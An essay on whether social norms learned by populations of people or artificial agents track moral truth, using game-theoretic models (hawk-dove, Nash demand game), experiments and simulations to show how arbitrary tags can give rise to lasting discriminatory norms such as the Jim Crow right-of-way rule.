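# Do the Social Norms That Populations Learn Track Moral Truth? Unjust Equilibria, Diversity and Outside Evaluation

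## Social norms, learning populations and the question of moral truth

Social norms are informal rules for how members of a group should behave towards one another, such as who speaks first, how to queue and what counts as a fair share. Nobody designs most of them. They develop over many separate encounters, as people, or artificial agents that learn from one another, adjust to what the others do. Both ethics and social science bear on whether norms that arise this way tend towards what is morally right, or whether a whole population can settle on an unjust norm and keep it.

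A traffic rule from the American South shows that a social norm can work and still be unjust. Jim Crow was the racial caste system that operated, mainly in the southern and border states, from 1877 to the mid-1960s. The Jim Crow Museum's *What was Jim Crow* lists among the system's rules of etiquette that white motorists had the right of way at all intersections. According to an account on the history website Bunk, some counties in the Deep South kept such rules through the 1950s, and the folklorist Stetson Kennedy told white drivers in his 1959 guide that they could claim "racial right-of-way over nonwhite motorists". The rule coordinated drivers at intersections because each could see the other's race, knew who would wait, and expected the other to know it too.

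### Norms, conventions and moral judgements

The most widely used philosophical definition of a social norm comes from Cristina Bicchieri. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they believe that enough of their group conforms (an empirical expectation), and that enough of the group expects them to conform and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). Without those beliefs, they would lose their motive for following it. A shared habit such as brushing one's teeth is different, because people keep it up whatever they think their neighbours do.

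Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they can be mistaken. The same entry describes a survey of landlords, published in 1972, in which all said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. A group can evidently keep up a norm that few of its members privately endorse.

Conventions are closely related to social norms. David Lewis, whose 1969 book revived the topic, understood a convention as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) calls an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, everyone wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform, and some other regularity would have served if people had happened to start with it. Self-interest is enough to sustain such a convention, but many social norms, such as those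 of honest dealing, require people to give something up when they comply. Economists often define social norms more broadly. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, counts any pattern of behavior that is self-enforcing within a group, which includes conventions.

The Jim Crow rule shows why the looser usage is useful. The rule fails Lewis's test because the driver who has to wait would much rather the other driver broke it and waited instead. Robert Sugden therefore widened the notion of convention to include patterns that sustain themselves even though the parties' interests conflict, and writers who speak of a "discriminatory convention" follow him. Lewis also expected conventions to become norms, since people who lose out when others don't conform tend to reproach them. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could keep to a convention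 for ever without thinking that anybody ought to.

A moral judgement is a claim about what is right or wrong, and its correctness does not depend on how many people act on it. So a norm can be in force and still be wrong. A motorist who thought in 1950 that the right-of-way rule was wrong was correct, even if every driver in the county obeyed it, herself included. The term "moral norm" can obscure the difference between following a norm and the norm being right. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024), a review of formal models, associates the term with unconditional conformity to an ideal, as opposed to conformity that depends on what others do. That distinction concerns people's motives, and a norm that is "moral" in this sense can still be wrong, because people have conformed unconditionally to some terrible ideals.

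### How a population learns a norm

A learning population is a group of agents, human or artificial, who adjust their behaviour by experience or by copying others. Modellers give such agents very simple rules. Under trial and error, an agent repeats what has paid and drops what has not. Under best reply, an agent remembers past encounters, treats the frequency of each past action as a forecast, and picks whatever would do best against it; Young adds a small probability ε that the agent acts at random instead. Or agents copy whoever is doing well. For a large population, theorists often summarise the spread of successful behaviour by the replicator equation,

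dx/dt = x(π − π̄),

where x is the share of the population that behaves in a given way, π the average payoff to that behaviour, and π̄ the average payoff to everyone. Behaviour that beats the average spreads. None of these rules requires an agent to have any view about fairness, or even to know why a behaviour pays.

Sontuoso describes a simulation of artificial agents that illustrates how a prohibition can be useful without having merit in itself. The agents gather berries, one kind of which is poisonous but harms them only after a delay. Rewarding the agents for punishing anyone who ate the poisonous kind raised their long-term rewards. Also rewarding them for punishing anyone who ate one harmless kind raised those rewards further, apparently because it gave them practice in enforcement.

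Driving gives the simplest case of where learning can end. In the game that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) takes over from Lewis, two players each get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not, which fits two drivers choosing between the left and the right. If somewhat more than half of the drivers keep right, keeping right pays better, more drivers take it up, and soon all of them do. The population has then reached an equilibrium: a state in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium too, and nothing moral hangs on which of the two a country gets. (Driving on the left in France is wrong, of course, but because it endangers people, and the same act in Britain endangers no one.)

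In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, the players want different outcomes. Hawks press their claim and doves yield. Two hawks who meet lose 2 each, two doves get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Suppose first that all players look alike and a fraction p of them play hawk. A hawk then averages 2 − 4p and a dove 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/3, and learning pushes the population towards that mixture, where everyone averages 2/3.

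Half of the players now get a red card and the other half a blue one. If blues play hawk against reds a little less than a third of the time, reds do better by playing hawk against blues. As reds grow more aggressive, blues do better by yielding, which makes aggression still more profitable for reds. The process stops when every red plays hawk against blues and every blue yields. In these meetings a red gets 2 and a blue gets 0. The average is 1, higher than the old 2/3, because the colour rule prevents damaging fights. Blues are worse off than when nobody could see colours, but a blue who alone switches to playing hawk against reds gets −2.

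Violence backed the Jim Crow rule. According to the museum, Black people who broke such norms risked their homes, their jobs and even their lives. The rule is therefore not evidence of whether a population would arrive at one like it without force. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, tested that with 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney. In the sessions with colours, an instructor shuffled coloured cards in full view and each player drew one, so everybody knew that the colours meant nothing. A computer paired the players afresh each round and told each player the opponent's colour. Sixteen sessions began with 32 rounds of hawk-dove. In 15 of them, one colour came to play hawk against the other, on average by about the halfway point.

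The players then played a second game with an added option, cooperation, which paid 3 to each if both chose it but left a lone cooperator open to exploitation by a hawk. In the last 11 rounds of that game, in the sessions where a colour rule had formed, 81% of meetings between an advantaged and a disadvantaged player still ended with one taking and the other yielding. Disadvantaged players cooperated with one another in about 90% of their meetings, compared with 4% for advantaged players. The order of play mattered a good deal, as a colour rule formed in only one of eight sessions when cooperation was available from the start.

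The experiment is strong evidence that an arbitrary label can become a rank without threats or differences in ability. But the screens reported how reds and blues were faring as groups, which made colour hard to ignore. Also, when players saw no colours, they played hawk about half the time, well above the predicted third, so the theory predicted the effect of labels better than the amount of fighting. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, got closer to the predicted mixture when they let players revise their moves continuously over two minutes. When the same players were matched across two separate populations, they moved clearly towards the very unequal equilibrium.

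A convention also differs from a norm. David Hume, and Sugden after him, thought that people who live under an arbitrary arrangement come to regard it as just, and Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis designed the second game with that idea in mind. But in each round their players only predicted the opponent's move and then chose their own, and neither task measured what they thought the opponent *ought* to do.

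### Which norm, for how long, and whether it is right

Students of norms usually ask how a norm emerges and what keeps it in place. In the hawk-dove model, a small accident decides whether the reds or the blues become dominant, while the survival of the result depends on its entrenchment, or how hard it is to displace. Mathematics and experiment can answer both questions, at least in part. Whether the norm is right is a separate question, and knowing that it is an equilibrium does not help answer it, since universal left-hand driving and the subordination of the blues are both equilibria. An unjust equilibrium is one that is stable for the agents in it but wrong by a moral standard that does not depend on the equilibrium being in force.

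O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, uses Charles Mills's distinction between the contract that would be justified and the contracts under which people have actually lived. Many of the models she surveys are built on the Nash demand game, in which two agents each claim a share of a resource and receive their claims only if these add up to no more than the whole. The models concern actual contracts, but she nevertheless calls some of their outcomes unfair. She assumes, roughly, that groups alike in every relevant way should get equal shares, a standard she brings to the models rather than deriving it from their learning rules.

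A process *tracks* moral truth only if its outcomes depend on what is morally right, and the exact conditions for that are contested. A match between the learned norm and the right one is therefore not enough to show tracking. If a population tossed a coin to choose between two norms and landed on the just one, it would have the right norm by luck.

### What "moral truth" could mean

"Moral truth" here means whatever makes a moral judgement correct, on any theory that allows some judgements to be correct. Theories differ about what that is, so what it means for social norms to track moral truth depends on the theory.

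Moral realists think that some arrangements are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes about them. On this view, the norms a population learns don't automatically track moral truth. Learners respond to payoffs and to one another, so moral facts could influence which norms they learn only if a norm's rightness affected how its followers fared or what people thought of it.

For a constructivist, moral truths are the principles that agents would accept if they reasoned under suitable conditions, for instance without knowing which colour of card they would draw. On this view, whether learned norms track moral truth depends on how closely real learning resembles that reasoning. In Sydney it did not resemble it closely, because all the players knew their colour before the first round.

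Functionalists hold that morality has a job, such as sustaining cooperation, and that the right norms are the ones that do it. This is where learning looks most likely to succeed, because a population that keeps what works may already be selecting for the thing that makes norms right. But a great deal turns on how one describes the job. If it is to prevent fights, the colour rule does well. If it is to sustain cooperation on terms that benefit every party, the rule fails, because the blues get nothing. (Social scientists also use "functionalism" for the practice of explaining a norm by the good it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard complaint about that practice, that the mere presence of a norm does not show what it is for, and that many norms are harmful or inefficient.)

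An error theorist says that moral judgements purport to state facts of a kind that does not exist. On this view, "the right-of-way rule was unjust" and "the right-of-way rule was just" are both false. A population's norms therefore have no moral truth to track, though one can still ask why people come to find their own norms fair.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Gilbert Harman holds that moral truths result from social convention and hold only relative to a convention. In its simplest form, this view implies that a population's norm always tracks moral truth, because the norm itself sets the standard by which it is judged. Anyone who thinks the right-of-way rule was unjust even in counties where all drivers followed it therefore rejects the simplest form of the view.

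### Kinds of diversity

"Diversity" also has several senses, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Diversity of social group means members carry different tags, which are visible marks of membership that have no bearing on ability, need or contribution. The Sydney cards were pure tags. O'Connor notes that in real societies the categories people use most to coordinate always include gender and age, and often race, religion, caste or class.

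A population can be diverse in preferences and moral outlook even if everybody looks the same, because people may want different things or disagree about what is fair. Sontuoso cites a model of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say. In the model, the division depends partly on how far people's personal values agree. The Sydney players presumably differed in outlook too, but the shuffle spread those differences across both colours, so the differences cannot explain why one colour came to yield rather than the other.

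Evaluators can also be diverse. In another model that Sontuoso reviews, the population splits into gossip groups, each with its own norm for deciding who has a good reputation. Members copy whatever earns higher payoffs, and under certain conditions all the groups converge on one norm, which penalises anyone who cooperates with a person of poor standing. These evaluators are part of the learning population, so their standards shift with the payoffs. Evaluators can also be outsiders, such as historians or visitors from a society with other norms. In either case, adding more evaluators helps little by itself, because people who all grew up under the same norm may share the same blind spot.

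## How identical agents can learn unjust norms

In the hawk-dove game, two doves split the proceeds equally and get 1 each, but this is not an equilibrium because either dove would do better as a hawk. It is therefore not very surprising that the coloured cards in Sydney turned into ranks. The Nash demand game is a harder test. Its equal split is an equilibrium and wastes nothing, so if learners still end up with an unequal norm, they do so even though a fair one would have worked just as well.

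### The Nash demand game

Two agents each demand a share of a resource without knowing the other's demand, and both get nothing if the demands total more than the resource. Modellers usually allow only a few demands to keep the mathematics manageable. O'Connor uses a resource of 10 and demands of 3, 5 and 7, called Low, Medium and High. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the agent whose demand is on the left.

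| | Other demands 3 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Demands 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Demands 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three of these cells are equilibria: 3 against 7, 5 against 5, and 7 against 3. Each uses up the whole resource. In every other cell, an agent could have done better by changing its own demand. If both demand 3, either could have got 7. If one demands 3 and the other 5, the first could have got 5. If one demands 5 and the other 7, or both demand 7, they get nothing, and either could have got something by asking for less. If agents could demand any amount, every division that uses up the whole resource would be an equilibrium, including 60/40 and 13/87, so self-interested reasoning alone does not single out the equal one.

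### One population without tags

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines two people dividing a chocolate cake. Neither has a special claim to it, and it will spoil if they cannot agree on a division. It seems obvious that they should share it equally. To explain how people might have come to do so, Skyrms modeled a population that plays this bargaining game repeatedly, with successful demands becoming more common and unsuccessful ones rarer.

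Suppose that nobody has a tag, that a share L of the population demands Low, and that a share H demands High. The average payoffs are then

Low: 3
Medium: 5(1 − H)
High: 7L

because Low is compatible with everything, Medium with everything except High, and High only with Low. If a third of the population makes each demand, Medium earns about 3.3, Low 3 and High about 2.3. Medium spreads and High shrinks, which makes Medium safer still, and eventually everyone demands 5. In that state a lone agent who asks for 7 gets nothing, and one who asks for 3 gets 3.

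Populations tend toward equal division because 5 against 5 is the only equilibrium in which both sides make the same demand. Without tags, an agent can't tell whether to take the high role or the low one. A 7–3 split therefore fails whenever two Highs meet and ask for more than the total, or two Lows meet and leave some of it unclaimed.

Such a pattern can still persist. Medium earns less than Low when more than two-fifths of the population demand High, and from some starting points it dies out. Low then always earns 3, while High earns an average of 7L, where L is the share of agents demanding Low. The two payoffs are equal when L = 3/7, so the population settles with 4/7 demanding High. High earns less than 3 when its share is above 4/7 and more than 3 when its share is below, so the share returns to 4/7 after a small change. Medium cannot re-enter, because an agent who demands 5 succeeds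 only against those demanding Low and earns an average of 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1.

Modellers call this the fractious state, and it is expensive. In about a third of meetings two Highs clash and get nothing. In nearly a fifth, two Lows leave 4 of the 10 unclaimed. Everyone averages 3, compared with 5 under equal division. (O'Connor describes the state as mostly Low with a smaller number of Highs. That is right for milder demands, such as 4 and 6, but with 3 and 7 the Highs are in the majority.)

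Equal division is the usual result, but not the only one. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, a population that starts from a random mixture reaches it about 62% of the time. Equal division becomes more likely if agents tend to meet others who make the same demand. Suppose an agent meets someone with the same demand with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. In the fractious state, Low still earns 3 and High earns 7(1 − r)L, so the two balance when (1 − r)L = 3/7. An agent who asks for 5 now averages 5r + 15/7, which is more than 3 once r exceeds 6/35 (about 17%). Medium can then invade, and the fractious state collapses. Neighbours who bargain with and copy one another create this sort of clustering, and the same paper finds that models with neighbourhoods converge on fair division much more reliably.

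The result depends on how behaviour passes from one agent to another. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) considers demands with a genetic basis and reports very different results from Skyrms's. This matters less for social norms, which people mostly learn by copying and by trial and error.

### Two tags and three equilibria

O'Connor then divides the population into two groups, say greens and yellows. Both groups have the same abilities, face the same payoffs and learn in the same way. The only change is that agents can see one another's group tags, so a green can ask for 5 from other greens and 3 from yellows. In the basic version, agents copy successful members of their own group only.

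Within each group, the outcomes are the same as in a population without tags, because everyone has the same tag. Between the groups, there are three stable outcomes. Both groups may ask for 5, which is an equity norm, or greens may ask for 3 and yellows for 7, or the reverse. The last two are discriminatory norms, under which one group regularly takes more than the other because of a tag.

Under the norm that favours yellows, greens ask for 3 and yellows ask for 7, and any agent who changes her demand alone does worse. If a green asks for 5, the two demands come to 12 and she gets 0 instead of 3. If she asks for 7, they come to 14 and she again gets 0. A yellow who asks for 5 or 3 gets only that amount instead of 7. Greens would all prefer the equity norm, but each of them does best by asking for 3 as long as yellows ask for 7.

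The fractious mixture, however, does not last between groups. As with the red and blue cards, once one group happens to demand High a little more often, the other drifts towards Low, and their demands diverge. Agents can use tags to work out who should ask for more, which they could not do in the untagged population. The clashes can then end, with one group permanently making the low demand.

### How little it takes, and how often it happens

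O'Connor argues in her survey, and at length in her 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*, that inequity can emerge when agents recognise social categories, condition their behaviour on them, and learn to do what benefits them. These minimal conditions do not include prejudice, threats or differences in ability. In an interview about the book, published by the UCI School of Social Sciences as *The Origins of Unfairness* (2021), she says that biases play an important role in real inequity, but that unfair conventions easily emerge without them.

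How often unjust norms emerge depends on the model. In an early simulation by Axtell, Epstein and Young, two groups reached the fair outcome more often than not, but regularly reached unfair ones too. O'Connor reports that unfair outcomes are highly probable in her own models under many reasonable conditions, and in her lecture slides (2025) she calls inequity the more likely outcome of cultural evolution.

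The third condition, that agents learn what benefits them, covers very different kinds of learners. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* studied agents who judge each payoff against an aspiration level. Markers helped them coordinate only when aspirations were neither too low nor too high, and became irrelevant when the equilibria were not equivalent. So a population can satisfy O'Connor's conditions, at least as she words them, without developing a norm based on tags.

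Models in which agents divide a cake they did not produce also leave out a common reason for unequal shares, which is that one side did more of the work. In *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, Cochran and O'Connor (2019) therefore added a production stage, in which two agents contribute to a joint project. Each agent first chooses to shirk, work or toil, which leaves it free time worth 6, 5 or 4 respectively. Two workers can finish the project, and so can a shirker and a toiler, but a shirker and a worker cannot. A finished project yields 10, and each agent then demands 4, 5 or 6 of it.

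This extra stage makes it possible to distinguish inequality, where one side gets a bigger share, from inequity, where rewards do not match contributions. If a toiler takes 6 and a shirker takes 4, the shares are unequal but equitable, because each agent ends up with 10 once free time is counted. If both take 5, the shares are equal but inequitable, because the toiler has done more work for the same reward.

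The table shows how often two groups with arbitrary tags arrived at each norm. In the first column, agents fix their demands in advance. In the second, they can ask for more or less depending on how hard their partner worked, so they can reward effort. Agents in the third column can do this too, but they belong to a population of ten. They choose the best reply to their last ten encounters, whereas agents in the first two columns imitate successful agents.

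| Norm between the groups | Equitable? | Fixed demands | Demands depend on partner's work | Small population with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, both take 5 | Yes | 20.0% | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| One toils and takes 6, one shirks and takes 4 | Yes | 11.4% | 3.0% | 17.1% |
| Both work, one takes 6 and one takes 4 | No | 16.6% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| One toils, one shirks, both take 5 | No | 33.4% | 46.2% | 22.0% |
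| One toils and takes 4, one shirks and takes 6 | No | 18.6% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| **All inequitable norms** | | **68.6%** | **56.4%** | **48.5%** |

In the remaining 9% of runs in the second column, some members of one group work harder than others, and the other group demands less from those who work harder. Cochran and O'Connor count these among the more equitable outcomes. In a single population without tags, everyone ended up working and taking 5 in 60% of runs, and all agents had the same expected payoff in the rest as well.

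Being able to reward effort helps little, because two agents dividing the product can avoid a clash either by giving more to whoever worked harder or by giving more to the yellow agent. Nothing in the learning process favours the rule based on effort.

The percentages in the first two columns are shares of starting points, assuming that every initial mixture of strategies is equally likely, but nobody knows how real populations start. The percentages also depend on how many equilibria of each kind the modeller's payoffs allow. The game with fixed demands has nine equilibria, six of them inequitable, if we count separately which group gets the better role. Picking one at random would produce inequity 67% of the time, close to the 68.6% that learning produced. The result is therefore better evidence that learning does little to favour equity than that it favours inequity. Varying that game's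 payoffs never raised the share of equitable outcomes above 44%, even with a joint product worth 400.

### Learning to be predictable

Replicator models treat behaviour as a short list of fixed strategies. Tang, Gelpí and Cunningham (2023), in *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used deep reinforcement learning agents, which have to work out what to do over many steps. A neural network chooses each agent's actions. The network starts with random weights, as *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* explains, and training gradually adjusts them in response to rewards.

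The agents could chop wood, mine stone, build houses, and buy or sell materials. Choppers succeeded at chopping 95% of the time and at mining 15% of the time, and miners had the reverse rates. Most agents in the "Wood" group were choppers and the rest were miners, with the proportions reversed in the "Stone" group. An agent could sell only if the market correctly predicted whether the agent was bringing wood or stone. The market was a learning network that received each agent's group label and a code unique to that agent. The 900 simulations had 64, 128 or 256 agents and majorities of different sizes. In half of the runs the market learned to predict, and in the other half its predictions were random.

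When the market guessed at random, minority agents stuck to what they were good at. The gap between the share of their time that they spent on the majority's trade and the share they spent on their own was −0.51. When the market learned to predict, the gap rose to 0.06, so on average they spent slightly more time on the work they were bad at, though runs varied a great deal. Majority agents earned more than under random guessing and minority agents earned less. The average reward for the two skills together went up. (The paper prints the same test statistic for this gain and for the minority's loss, so one of the two is probably a slip.)

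Tang and colleagues conclude that stronger norms make the group more successful at the minority's expense. But their baseline is a market that guesses at random, which is easy to outperform because it turns away about half of all sales. The comparison doesn't show whether the group benefited from the norm itself or just from a market that predicted better than chance.

*Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, made a better comparison. In the first population, agents had labels that were unrelated to skill. The market learned to treat agents as individuals, and its predictions matched their true skills 95% of the time. In the second, the label correlated with skill, so that majority specialists outnumbered minority ones by two to one. Agents still had individual codes,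 but the market learned the label faster, and minority agents adapted to its expectations before it had learned who they were. Compared with the first population, majority agents gained 1.36 in reward and minority agents lost 3.62. The collective reward was slightly lower, so the norm brought the group no overall benefit compared with a market that treats agents as individuals.

In both set-ups, minority agents suffer because the label is accurate for most of their group but not for them. A tag in the strict sense has no bearing on ability, so the label is not yet one. In their third study, Gelpí and colleagues made it one by replacing the agents, a fifth at a time, with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their labels. Finally, they replaced the market with an untrained one. The newcomers learned to act out the stereotype, the new market learned it from them, and the collective reward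 fell further.

The team also had 447 people play either an agent or the market, facing behaviour recorded from one of the simulations. People who played agents became less likely to bring what they were good at when the market expected something else. People who played the market overestimated how alike the members of a group were, by 19 percentage points in the condition where every original agent had gone. Only 13% of them judged the game's world even somewhat unfair, and 41% called it somewhat or very fair. Because each person played against a recording, the study shows people fitting into an existing norm, not a human group creating one.

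Language-model agents may be more inclined to copy discrimination than to invent it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had such agents divide 10 units between members of different groups. Agents that shared equally in every live run showed favouritism of 5.6 after reading a scripted history in which each group favoured itself. The figure was 0.2 when the history contained only their own past choices and 5.0 when it contained only other agents' choices. The task differs too much from produce-and-trade to count as a test of that study, but the results show that agents do not always discriminate by a tag they can see.

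### Unjust, inefficient and arbitrary equilibria

In the demand game, an unjust equilibrium can be efficient. The fractious state is inefficient because two agents who meet share an average of only 6 of the available 10. The discriminatory norm uses the full 10, as the equity norm does. Suppose greens and yellows start in the fractious state and move to the norm that favours yellows. In meetings between the groups, yellows' average payoff rises from 3 to 7, while greens' stays at 3. Neither group loses, so anyone who cares only about efficiency should welcome the change and has no reason to prefer equal division to the result.

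An equilibrium is arbitrary when another would also have worked and only chance decided between them. The discriminatory norm is arbitrary because it could just as well have favoured the greens, but driving on the left is also arbitrary and wrongs nobody. Some unjust equilibria do not result from chance. Yellows may be able to hold out for 7 because they are richer and a failed bargain hurts them less, which explains their advantage but hardly makes it fair.

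The judgement that the 7/3 split is unjust comes from the standard of equal shares that O'Connor brings to the model. The table contains only numbers, and the learning rules respond only to them. If the yellows had baked most of the cake, or were hungry when the greens had just eaten, the split might be quite fair, though the table and its equilibria would be the same. Cochran and O'Connor likewise bring in the principle that equal contributions deserve equal rewards. They also point out that their models include no belief that anyone *ought* to follow the norm.

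### Is a three-demand game too simple?

A table with nine cells describes any society very thinly, but O'Connor (2017) argues in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity* that a model can be informative about real injustice because it doesn't fit the world. If inequity appears even after the modeller has removed prejudice, violence and unequal talent, then inequity can arise without them, and a society that got rid of them could still have discriminatory norms. This argument requires only that the conditions left in the model be common in real life, as categories and self-interested learning plainly are.

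The restriction to three demands does not obviously favour unfairness either. Equal division is one of three equilibria between the groups in that game, but it would be one of nine if agents could demand any whole number from 1 to 9. Inequity has also appeared under imitation, best reply and deep reinforcement learning, with and without production. This matters because evolutionary accounts of justice, as *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* (2000) describes them, rest on the robustness of the principles they explain. If robustness helps to explain equal sharing in populations without tags, it also helps to explain discrimination in populations with tags.

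The reply is weaker as a prediction, because the model omits habits that real people bring to bargaining. O'Connor cites experiments in which people playing the Nash demand game almost always asked for half, even when they might have gained by asking for more. A population with a strong habit of equal sharing starts close to the equity norm, so results from random starting points are a poor guide to where it will end up. The Sydney players presumably had the same habit, yet a colour rule still formed in nearly every session that began with hawk-dove. That game, however, offered them no stable way to share equally.

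The models also leave out much of the history. A review of O'Connor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her arguments as "how possibly" arguments and considers the objection that they are too "bloodless", since violence, terror and greed plainly helped build real systems of oppression. The reviewer thinks the models are still a good guide to how unfairness is likely to arise in many real conditions, and leaves it to historians and others to identify when privileged people chose to exploit an unfair convention. O'Connor accepts that a model of free bargaining does not capture the conquest and enslavement that Charles Mills wrote about. The demand game is therefore not an account of how the Jim Crow right-of-way rule arose, but it does suggest that ending the violence would not have been enough to end the rule, because a Black driver who went first while everyone else still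 followed it would have risked a collision.

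## Why unjust norms last

If many Black drivers had ignored the right-of-way rule and gone first, white drivers would have had to start slowing down at intersections, and the rule would have been at risk of collapse. A norm's entrenchment is how hard it is to displace. One measure is the threshold, the share of agents who must deviate before the others do better by changing their behaviour too. The other is the expected time until the norm gives way. Two norms with the same threshold can have very different lifetimes, because a norm's lifetime also depends on how often agents deviate, how many agents there are and how long they remember what others did.

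An entrenched norm can be unpopular. Suppose a norm gives yellows 7 and greens 3, and greens make up nine-tenths of the population. The greens would be glad to see the norm go, yet it can last. A fashion, by contrast, can be popular and disappear within a year. Entrenchment also differs from legitimacy, which means that a norm deserves obedience, or at least that people think it does. A norm may last three centuries only because nobody could gain by breaking it alone, whether it is good or bad.

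### Memory, best replies and mistakes

The best-known estimates of how long such norms last come from *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000). It simulates agents who play the demand game, each asking for 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie (the demands of 3, 5 and 7 in the payoff table). In each period, the program draws half as many random pairs as there are agents, so an agent plays once on average. Each agent makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, given what her last m opponents demanded. If seven of her last ten opponents asked for Low and three for Medium, she expects 4.9 from High, 5 from Medium and 3 from Low, so she asks for Medium.

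With probability ε she instead picks one of the three demands at random, by mistake or as an experiment. (A third of these picks are the best reply anyway, so with an ε of 20% she makes a different demand about 13% of the time.) Without these departures, a population that reached a norm would never leave it.

With no tags, the simulation ends up in one of two regimes. In one run with 100 agents, a memory of 10 and an ε of 20%, nearly everyone expected Medium after 80 periods, which is the equity norm. From a different starting point, the population had reached a fractious state after 150 periods, with agents demanding either High or Low. An agent who has never met a Medium demand will never make one except by mistake, since High then always yields more than Medium. The agents received about a quarter of a pie each, compared with half under the equity norm. No lasting classes formed, because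 the same agent would demand High for a while and later Low. The fractious state lasted for more than a billion periods.

Axtell and colleagues then measured how long a population starting in the fractious state takes to reach the equity norm. With only 10 agents, a memory of 13 and an ε of 10%, it took more than 100,000 periods on average. The waiting time grows exponentially with memory length and with the number of agents. The researchers put it at around a million periods for a memory of 18 and around a thousand in easier settings. These numbers do not fit a single exponential curve very well, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

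Weisbuch (2018) points out in *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* that a person who bargained once a day for 80 years would play 29,200 games. At one game a day, 100,000 periods is about 270 years, a million is about 2,700 years, and a billion is nearly three million years. If a society of only ten people has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping an unjust norm in each period, someone who plays daily for 80 years has about a 3% chance of living to see it happen. Axtell and colleagues add that change may be much faster where people mostly meet their neighbours, because a few agents can switch locally first.

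### Two tags

In the second version of the model, half of the agents carry a dark tag and half a light one. Agents remember each opponent's tag and demand, and respond to a new opponent based on what past opponents with that opponent's tag demanded. The three regimes are equity, discrimination and fractiousness, and the regime between the groups can differ from the regimes within them.

Axtell and colleagues show four runs, each with 50 agents of each type, a memory of 20 and an ε of 20%. In the first, nearly equal sharing prevailed everywhere after 150 periods. In the second, dark and light agents shared equally with one another, but light agents were often in dispute among themselves. In the third, after 225 periods, both groups shared equally among themselves, but dark agents took 70 from light agents and left them 30. Axtell and colleagues found the outcome of the fourth run most disturbing.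 After 260 periods, dark agents dominated light agents and shared equally among themselves, while light agents wasted part of their resources in disputes with one another. Every agent nearly always gave the best reply to her own experience.

The famous waiting times are all for the fractious state without tags. Readers can easily think the times apply to this discriminatory state, because Axtell and colleagues say in their introduction that they will estimate how long it takes to leave discriminatory regimes. They did not measure the two-tag case because exits were too rare to study, even with 10 agents of each type, a memory of 10 and an ε of 10%, and they call the expected duration an open problem. The simulation therefore supports the claim that class divisions last much longer than fractiousness, but it doesn't show how much longer.

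### How many people have to deviate

The payoffs help to explain this difference. Suppose that yellows demand 7 from greens, and greens ask for 3. Now a share q of the greens whom a yellow remembers asked for 5 instead. If she keeps demanding 7, she succeeds only against the rest and expects 7(1 − q). If she asks for 5, she succeeds against all of them. She therefore drops her High demand when

5 > 7(1 − q), that is, when q > 2/7, or about 29%.

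Under the equity norm, suppose that a share h of remembered opponents demanded 7. Asking for 5 then pays 5(1 − h), while asking for 3 always pays 3. An agent gives in when

3 > 5(1 − h), that is, when h > 2/5, or 40%.

Other deviations could also upset each norm, but they take more people.

| Norm in force | Who deviates, and to what | Who then changes, and to what | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
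| Yellows 7, greens 3 | Greens ask for 5 | Yellows ask for 5 | More than 29% |
| Yellows 7, greens 3 | Yellows ask for 3 | Greens ask for 7 | More than 43% |
| Yellows 7, greens 3 | Greens ask for 7 | Yellows ask for 3 | More than 57% |
| Yellows 7, greens 3 | Yellows ask for 5 | Greens ask for 5 | More than 60% |
| Both 5 | One side asks for 7 | The other side asks for 3 | More than 40% |
| Both 5 | One side asks for 3 | The other side asks for 7 | More than 71% |

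The first row also shows that the most effective protest is to ask for an equal share. Greens who do this need to convince yellows that they make up 29% of the greens, while greens who try to reverse the inequality by demanding 7 need almost twice that percentage.

The fractious state is less stable than either norm. An agent who remembers 40% High, 43% Low and 17% Medium demands expects a payoff of 3 whether she demands High, Low or Medium, and remembering slightly more Medium demands tips her towards Medium. Agents in a fractious population always remember a mixture of High and Low, so a modest run of Medium demands can be enough to switch them, whereas agents under a discriminatory norm remember the other group making the same demand nearly every time.

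The gap between 29% and 40% makes the equity norm stochastically stable, meaning that when errors are rare, the population spends nearly all its time there in the very long run. If agents have a memory of 13, a yellow needs at least 4 contrary memories to abandon High, while an agent under the equity norm needs at least 6 to abandon Medium. Any particular mistaken demand has a probability of ε/3, where ε is the error rate. A given run of six such mistakes is therefore 900 times less likely than a given run of four when ε is 10%, and 90,000 times less likely when ε is 1%. A real transition requires several agents to have such memories at about the same time. This changes the ratios, but they still grow as errors become rarer, so the population becomes more likely to be at the equity norm in the long run.

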